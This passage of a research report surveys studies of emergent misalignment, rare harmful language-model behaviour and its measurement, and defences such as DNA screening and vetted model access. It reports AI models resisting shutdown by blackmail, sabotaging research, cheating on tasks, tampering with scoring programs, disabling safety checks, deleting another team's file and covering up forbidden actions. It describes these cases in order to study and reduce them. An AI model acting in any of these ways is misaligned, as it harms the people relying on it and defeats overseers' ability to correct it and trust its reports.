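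Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They produced 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on right or wrong answers. They tested each copy on 44 unrelated prompts, counting answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. In every subject, only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned.

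To compare the copies, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many components called features. They built it from the activity of GPT-4o's base model, the version before post-training, and obtained 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 that had become most active after training on wrong answers, then artificially strengthened each one to see what the model did.

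The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the copies trained on wrong answers. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the others. Since the tool came from the base model, this is good evidence that training on wrong answers amplified something that existed before post-training.

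But a feature is not a complete character with stable aims. Six of the ten features with the strongest effects were directly or loosely related to sarcasm, which suggests that some of the misaligned copies were partly playing a character who gives terrible advice as a joke. The copies trained on obviously wrong answers were also the most likely to give absurd ones. Artificially strengthening a feature also doesn't show that it would ever become that active in normal use.

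The feature could still reveal changes that ordinary tests missed. When only 5% of the training answers were wrong, the feature became more active, although the copies still scored 0% for misalignment. Wang and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks. That copy also scored 0%, but the feature was more active in it, and it had become more likely to deceive users and disable safety checks.

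### Bringing harmful behaviour back with more training

If post-training had erased the harmful personas, a model with safety training should be harder to corrupt than one without it. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing safety-trained GPT-4o with a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Both became highly misaligned after training on wrong answers, and the earlier safety training made no meaningful difference.

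Safety training did help in similar experiments that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own replies. Versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering, ended up substantially less misaligned with safety training than without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own replies than when it copies someone else's. Copying can teach a model to write something it would almost never have written otherwise. Some of the corrupted versions of o3-mini mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which is further evidence that they had taken on a character.

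Misaligned models were also easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%. A developer who finds this kind of misalignment can therefore greatly reduce a model's harmful tail. But because models change this easily, one that passes its tests today might fail them after someone trains it on careless data.

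Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested the protective effect of safety training more closely in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used reinforcement learning on 11 small chat models in three simulated settings. The model was either a life coach talking to people with problems such as substance abuse, a general chatbot advising people who were considering something harmful for the first time, or a chatbot discussing politics. Half the simulated users gave high scores to replies that pleased them, even if those replies encouraged harmful behaviour or simply echoed their politics. The models could also earn high scores safely, for example by asking thoughtful questions.

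In the life-coach setting, larger models learned to exploit these users less. Safety training seems to be the reason, because two medium-sized models without post-training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same medium size showed little or no exploitation. In the other two settings, larger chat models exploited users more. Describing the general chatbot as a therapist in its instructions was enough to remove this link.

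Eshuijs and colleagues also sampled 100 replies from each model before reinforcement learning, but the harmfulness of these replies did not reliably predict the model's later behaviour. One mid-sized model showed no exploitation at first and resisted it for half the training, but then exploited more than the two smaller models in its family. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of replies, and reinforcement learning can make such a behaviour common after rewarding it a few times.

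Harmful training may do more than bring out a harmful character already present in the model. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that it also damages the model's general ability to portray characters. For each of four models, they compared the original with a version trained on insecure code and a version trained on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, and each character answered 30 moral questions ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

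Training on insecure code made the answers cruder. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before the training and in 73% afterwards. After training on secure code, the figure was 48%. The characters also became less consistent. When one character answered the same question repeatedly, the answers typically varied about four times as much as before. After training on secure code, they varied about two and a half times as much, so harmless training caused much of this instability too. The models' general knowledge did not measurably decline, so the training had not simply made them worse at everything.

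The differences between the characters' average answers grew by 70% after training on insecure code, which resembles the effect of a campaign that widens the spread of dispositions. The result is better evidence that narrow training disturbs every character at once than that it produces more extremely harmful ones. The questions were about moral opinions, not willingness to do harm, and answers can move apart only because they jump to the ends of a six-point scale.

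### How far training in values spreads

The persona selection model implies that developers could also change the available characters before post-training begins. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small models from scratch on sets of text that differed only in their content about AI. The models then answered questions by choosing between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. Some questions involved situations similar to those in the added documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

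| Text about AI in pre-training | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the text, but they cut harmful choices by four-fifths or more, even on the textbook questions. The effect persisted after both models had identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with these documents made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

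The ordinary model's 45% may reflect a lack of any strong preference more than a harmful character, since choosing at random between two options would give 50%. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which a simple theory of good and bad role models would not predict. The documents about well-behaved AI changed the model's starting behaviour, but they did not prevent emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later trained the models on harmful data.

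*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied a more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In tests with fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in these tests it used software tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had not covered such situations and that the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. One would expect this if post-training had improved the character called Claude more than the other AI characters the model can play.

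They then compared several kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Average rate of harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that explain the AI's values | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. They still matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of similar dilemmas. The quality of the explanations seems to have been decisive, since the rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's published principles.

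The advice conversations also improved the model's behaviour more than the similar dilemmas did on a broader set of automated tests. Training that never sampled the harmful behaviour removed about 95% of it, which is strong evidence against the share claim for harmful behaviour common enough to measure.

A low rate on one test can be misleading. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with improved methods. Training on similar dilemmas had changed the behaviour the tests measured much more than it had changed the model's character.

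In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also found that improvements can spread. They had AI agents design training to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not used, to longer conversations, and to larger models. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure, which would not include a rare persona that nobody has seen.

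Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less optimistic. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and his colleagues tried many versions before they found training that generalised well. Their most obvious approach, training on examples that closely resembled the tests, was among those that generalised poorly.

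None of these studies measured behaviour as rare as one reply in a million. Their best results were rates of around 1%, so they show that training can reduce behaviour common enough for them to detect, but not what happens to much rarer behaviour.

### Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for

Models sometimes cause harm that nobody requested. The version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test prompts even before training on wrong answers. In about half of these cases, a user had asked for help with an ordinary personal problem and the model recommended suicide. OpenAI had trained this version to comply with every request and used it only for internal tests, so the results are better evidence of what can happen without safety training than of what the public would encounter.

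The blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4 is closer to ordinary use, because the model had gone through normal post-training and nobody told it to blackmail anyone. But the researchers built the scenario to make blackmail tempting. The result shows that the behaviour can arise without a request, though it gives little evidence of how often real situations resemble the test.

Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems outside such tests, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A harmful persona is only one possible cause. An AI agent might break into a computer because it is playing a malicious character or because it is pursuing a legitimate task without regard for the rules, and the record of its actions could look the same in both cases. Investigators therefore want to examine the model's reasoning, but Lindsey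 warns that newer models do more of it without writing it down.

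## Measuring rare bad behaviour in language models at the scale of use

The best training methods in Kutasov and his colleagues' experiments reduced harmful actions to about 1% of test runs. But people send language models billions of queries a day, so a behaviour too rare for an ordinary test to detect can still occur thousands of times. Researchers have therefore begun to estimate the rates of failures they have seen only a few times or never.

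### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer sends a model a million queries and finds no harmful replies. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000, or about e^(−1,000,000p). That chance falls to about 5% when p is three in a million, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. After n queries with no harmful replies, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

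At a billion queries a day, a rate of three per million would produce 3,000 harmful replies daily. The developer would need three billion trials without a harmful reply to show, with the same confidence, that the model gives no more than one a day.

Clean tests are also little help in judging whether training shrank the tail. If training cut the rate of some behaviour from one in 10 million to one in a billion, the model's chance of passing the million-query test would rise from 90% to 99.9%. Harmful replies would fall from 100 a day to one, so the share claim would be badly wrong, but the model would probably pass the test both before and after training.

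### Forecasting the worst queries

A tester who records only whether each reply was harmful loses useful information. A query that gets a refusal 999 times in 1,000 is more dangerous than one that always gets a refusal, although a single reply to each would usually look the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this difference to predict failures that had not yet happened. Their method has four steps:

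1. Collect a few hundred queries that might draw out one kind of harmful answer.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces that answer.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
4. Plot the scores against how rare such queries are, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries.

If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the line is

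−log(−log Q(n)) = A + B × log n

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the share of cases above a high threshold shrinks roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assumed the scores followed this pattern, then checked their forecasts against much larger sets of queries.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries become ten times rarer. A straight line implies that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

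| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

An ordinary test of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harmful answers, but someone who took the worst of a million queries and sent it 15 times would expect to get one.

Jones and colleagues tested two models Anthropic released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both from before post-training. Another model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

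Most of these experiments used one fixed sentence as the "harmful answer", because its probability takes little computation to calculate. But a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would elicit that information more than half the time.

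They also tried a simpler method, whose result is more revealing for a claim about averages because it uses only the average and SD of all the test queries' scores. It fits a bell curve to those scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −log p follows a lognormal distribution. The lognormal fit underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fitted to the top ten. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line overestimated more often than not.

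The gap between the two fits was much wider when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a given level of danger. The fit to the tail was typically off by a factor of about six, and the lognormal fit by a factor of 2,000 or more.

The average and spread of a model's elicitation probabilities were therefore a poor guide to its worst queries, as with the two hypothetical cities that had the same middle but different tails. But this doesn't show that the tail stays put when training moves the average. If training lowered every score by the same amount, the straight line would imply far fewer dangerous queries. In the example above, training that turned every chance of 1 in 100 into 1 in 1,000, and every 1 in 10,000 into 1 in a million, would make queries beyond any given level of danger ten times rarer. Jones and colleagues tested models from before and after post-training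 but pooled the results, so their figures do not show whether training lowers all scores equally.

Jones and colleagues also found cases in which no single query was especially dangerous, but a large number of queries together were still likely to produce a harmful answer.

The forecasts have been tested over increases of at most a thousandfold. They also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will soon send different queries. The line is fitted to only ten data points, so an unusual batch of test queries can change its slope considerably.

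### Replaying real conversations

Test queries may differ from what ordinary users write, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid both problems. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

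The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. To check whether the replays looked realistic, the researchers used a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify whether each transcript came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of real conversations.

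Forecasts based on recent conversations differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.75 on average. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 6 or 18. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, and OpenAI may be able to fix these differences.

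For GPT-5.4, the replays were no better overall than a forecast that assumed each kind of misbehaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model. They were more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds. But forecasts matter most when rates change substantially, and the replays were more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half.

Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To be 95% sure of catching all of them, they needed each kind to be common enough to appear 20 times on average. The result therefore excludes only new kinds more common than 20 in 700,000, which is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 replies.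 At a billion replies a day, a new kind of failure just below that limit would occur more than 28,000 times daily.

The rule of three would give a much lower limit of about 1 in 230,000 for the same number of conversations. But the rule applies when a tester knows what to look for and recognises it every time. A researcher searching for unfamiliar misbehaviour needs several examples to notice a pattern.

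### Estimators for rarer events

Replaying more conversations is an expensive way to find rare failures, because nearly all the replies are harmless. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. They create it by adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. The correction, known as importance sampling, gives each harmful reply the weight

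chance of that reply from the original model / chance of it from the unsafe version

The average weight, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates how often the original model would reply harmfully to the same query. Suppose the original replies harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time. Each harmful reply then has a typical weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, the average weight is 0.0001, which matches the original's true rate. Sampling the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful replies.

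In tests on small open models, Angell and colleagues used 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The results matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many replies. The technique depends on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of harmful reply as the original model. If the original's rarest harmful replies came from a persona that the adjustment did not strengthen, the unsafe version might never write them, and the estimate would be too low with no sign of the error.

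Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a query. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasing could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They also had to use extreme value theory to extrapolate from single queries to everything users might send.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that searches for rare prompts instead of rare replies. It needs no access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues used it to measure how often a model's output exceeds a limit such as 20,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) or repeats itself almost endlessly.

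RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest output. It makes small changes to these to find 900 more prompts whose output is at least as long, then repeats the process, each time keeping the tenth with the longest output.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high setting for reasoning, the longest tenth began at 878 tokens, the longest tenth of those at 1,719 and the longest tenth of those at 8,118. In this last group, 33.5% of the prompts reached 20,000. The overall probability is therefore

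0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. RareTrap needed 3,700 queries and produced hundreds of examples. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one.

These probabilities are for 40-token prompts that RareTrap picks using random numbers and the vocabulary of a small language model. Few people would type anything like these prompts, so the probabilities are not rates in real use, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of prevalence. Switching to a different small model changed some results by up to a factor of 100.

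RareTrap would also be harder to use to search for malice than for long replies. A reply of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, so the search can measure its progress. If a persona is perfectly polite until a particular phrase appears, the search would have no partial progress to measure.

Both teams checked their methods against ordinary sampling, so they could test them only on events common enough for it to find. Neither has shown that its estimates are accurate for one-in-a-million events.

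### Whether the average and the tail move together

A direct test of the share claim would measure the same behaviour in one model before and after some training, both on typical queries and on the most dangerous ones. None of these studies reports such a test, though a few of their results come close.

Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. They first recorded one reply to each request, generated by taking the most likely token at every step. They then sampled 10,000 replies to each request and counted how many requests got at least one harmful reply.

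| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with a harmful reply, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models that did better on one try also did better on 10,000 tries, which counts against the share claim. Even with the best model, about 56 requests eventually got a harmful reply. But the one-try figures for the last four models rest on five, five, three and one harmful replies, so their order could easily be chance. The two models that tied on one try differed by ten percentage points after 10,000. The table also compares different models from different developers, so it does not show what training did to any one of them.

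The RareTrap results include two comparisons in which different models received prompts from the same source. In the comparison of output length, the model with the higher median was less likely to produce an extremely long output. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote a median of 386 tokens, against 329 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but was only half as likely to exceed 20,000 (0.9% against 1.8%). In the comparison of repetition, Qwen3-14B had both a much lower median score than GPT-OSS-20B and about a tenth of its chance of extreme repetition.

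Williams and colleagues followed one family of models through several releases. Their figures cover different kinds of failure, some much rarer than others:

| Harmful replies per 100,000 in real use | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
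| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Support for extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The rates moved in different directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, sexual content became 59% more common, while unsafe help with self-harm became a third less common. A developer who tracked only the most common failure would not have known how the rates of rarer ones were changing.

This is still weak evidence for the share claim. Sexual content and support for extremism are separate problems, not mild and severe forms of the same one, so there is little reason to expect their rates to move together. Changes in what users asked for and in OpenAI's instructions to the models may also have affected the rates. The lowest rates are also very uncertain, because 0.8 per 100,000 in about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations means around two replies.

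Instructions can also change a model's average behaviour. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. Models often cheated by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Average cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with instructions than without.

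The large fall in the average is evidence against the share claim for common cheating, and the eight models support the remainder claim. The other 14 models may also cheat. Each attempted only 23 tasks under the strictest instructions, so a model that passed none of them by cheating could still pass up to 12% of such tasks that way.

### How much models differ on a common failure

AI agents cheat often enough that small tests can compare models. The safety company Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

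According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as of December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest reported rate, 62.8%, nearly 80 times that of GPT-6.2 Astra. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Differences this large between models of the same generation suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce common failures, but they show much less about rare ones. The test has 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, and even the best model's cheating rate equals 8,000 runs in a million. A model could rank first on this test and still be more likely than other models to do something catastrophic once in 10 million runs.

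Tests of single agents may also underestimate how often agents behave badly when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. Many copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

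The rule of three assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely. A million runs without cheating by agents working alone would therefore not give a reliable upper limit on the rate of cheating among agents that can see one another's work, because one rare failure there could lead to hundreds more.

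## Defences that work when some extreme actors remain

Reducing the number of actors willing to do great harm is only one way to prevent it. Governments and companies can also make dangerous capabilities harder to get, stop more attempts, and limit the damage when an attempt succeeds.

### Expected harm as a product

If attacks do separate damage and the factors don't affect one another, then

expected harm = number of extreme actors × chance that each gets the capability × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

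Suppose there are 1,000 extreme actors. Each has a 10% chance of getting a powerful weapon, everyone who gets one uses it, and 10% of attempts succeed. Each success kills a million people in a different city. The expected result is ten successes and ten million deaths. A tenfold cut in the number of actors, their chance of getting a weapon, the success rate, or the deaths per success would lower expected deaths to one million, so a government should start with whichever cut is cheapest. Halving all four would lower them to 625,000.

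This changes if all the attackers have the same target. A city of a million people can be destroyed only once, so the first success does all the damage.

| Change | Expected successes | Expected deaths, different cities | Expected deaths, same city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 million | 1 million |
| Tenfold cut in actors, access or success | 1 | 1 million | 632,000 |
| Tenfold cut in damage | 10 | 1 million | 100,000 |
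| Tenfold cuts in two of actors, access and success | 0.1 | 100,000 | 95,000 |

When one success is enough, limiting the damage saves many more lives than a single cut of the same size elsewhere. Defences that prevent successes also work better together than alone. In the last column, the first tenfold cut saves 368,000 lives and the second saves another 537,000, so an evaluator who tested either defence alone would underestimate what it could add to the other.

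The factors may also depend on one another. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actors are skilled and succeed 91% of the time, while the other 900 succeed 1% of the time. The average success rate is still 10%. A new control on the weapon stops nine in ten of the unskilled actors who would have got it, but none of the skilled ones. The number of armed actors falls by 81%, from 100 to 19, but the expected number of successes falls by only 8%, from 10 to 9.2.

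Barriers can fail together. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time, independently, both fail 1% of the time. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, both fail 5% of the time. This matters in practice in biology, because AI design tools could weaken the screening of DNA orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one response, a prototype from Google DeepMind that puts a watermark in AI-generated protein designs without spoiling their function. Companies that make DNA could use the watermark as an additional check.

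### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely buy synthetic DNA made to their specifications. The supplier can check whether the requested sequence matches that of a dangerous organism and whether the customer is a genuine researcher. Like the change in Britain's household gas, these checks can prevent deaths without changing what anyone wants.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary until the government announced a new policy on 5 November 2026. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that draws on one in *Science*, explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted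 whether the agency in charge would have enough money to carry it out.

The U.S. DNA screening policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers anyway, which would make misuse harder for a skilled person acting alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the gap by passing legislation that has already been drafted.

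The policy also does not apply abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, which could spread the practice faster than diplomacy would.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims by 2030 for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of companies screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an order sent to a random company would fail 72% of the time. That would cut the access factor to 28% of its previous level for someone who made one attempt. The calculation assumes that buyers can't tell which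 companies screen, and Monrad and colleagues want policies to preserve that uncertainty.

Such gains may not last. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that enforcement is falling behind as harmful agents become technically easier to make. Bostrom proposes a stricter arrangement, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone and laboratories don't own their own DNA synthesis machines.

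### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies can restrict access to a capability by vetting users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected cyberdefenders and providers of critical software. About 150 organisations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). If these organisations fix the flaws the model finds in their systems, attacks are less likely to succeed, even if attackers later get an equally capable model.

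In June Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the older model can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split for the November versions, and organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

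Anthropic expected Fable and Mythos to misbehave at similar rates because they are the same underlying model. The protection comes from the classifiers and the vetting, so it doesn't require changing the values of the model or its users.

At launch, Claude Fable 5's classifiers intervened in just under 5% of sessions. If one session in a million were dangerous, they would flag almost 50,000 harmless sessions for every dangerous one. A test for future terrorists would have the same problem, but its false alarms could deprive people of their freedom, whereas a Fable user only gets a weaker answer. Those weaker answers still hinder scientists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced Fable's biology blocks by about 85%, while continuing to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

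Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, one that would unlock a whole class of harmful requests, and found none. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with testers finding one every 330 hours or so. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such bypasses, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

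Restricting one model achieves little if another offers the same help. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass gave users nothing new, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws the researchers had got Fable to find. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it adds that US government researchers tested the safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

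### Preventive policing

Access controls do little if a weapon's ingredients are everywhere, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's thought experiment. Deterrence also fails against the apocalyptic residual, the actors who would accept any punishment. Bostrom concludes that a civilisation facing such a weapon would need "extremely effective preventive policing", meaning that the state could detect anyone preparing mass destruction and stop them in time.

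Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that monitoring the entire world, at $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1% of its economic output. Whether it would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent activities.

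The system would have to be extremely reliable. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and a single success destroyed civilisation, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 to keep the risk below 10%. A country with 1% of these people that refused to take part would leave 80 attempts unwatched. Bostrom therefore thinks that controlling some weapons would also require a global authority strong enough to make every state cooperate.

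Mistakes in identifying plotters would harm many innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. Even keeping to this ratio would require a very accurate system. If one person in a million were a plotter, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

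Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its beliefs on everyone else, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He adds that a harmful ideology could capture a world government and prevent any rival system from showing a better way. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, but says the case for surveillance grows roughly in proportion to the probability that his hypothesis is true.

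The case for surveillance depends heavily on how likely devastation is without it. Suppose surveillance would lower the risk of devastation from 20% to 2% but create a 10% risk of lasting tyranny. It would be worthwhile only if the tyranny were less than 1.8 times as bad as the devastation. If the original risk of devastation were 1%, even eliminating it would be worthwhile only if the tyranny were less than a tenth as bad.

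Nielsen cites the Stasi, the KGB and the Gulag as reasons to be extremely reluctant about surveillance, but thinks people should investigate whether a better design is possible. He notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while giving strong guarantees of privacy and liberty. Nobody has yet shown how to build it, and he doesn't offer a design.

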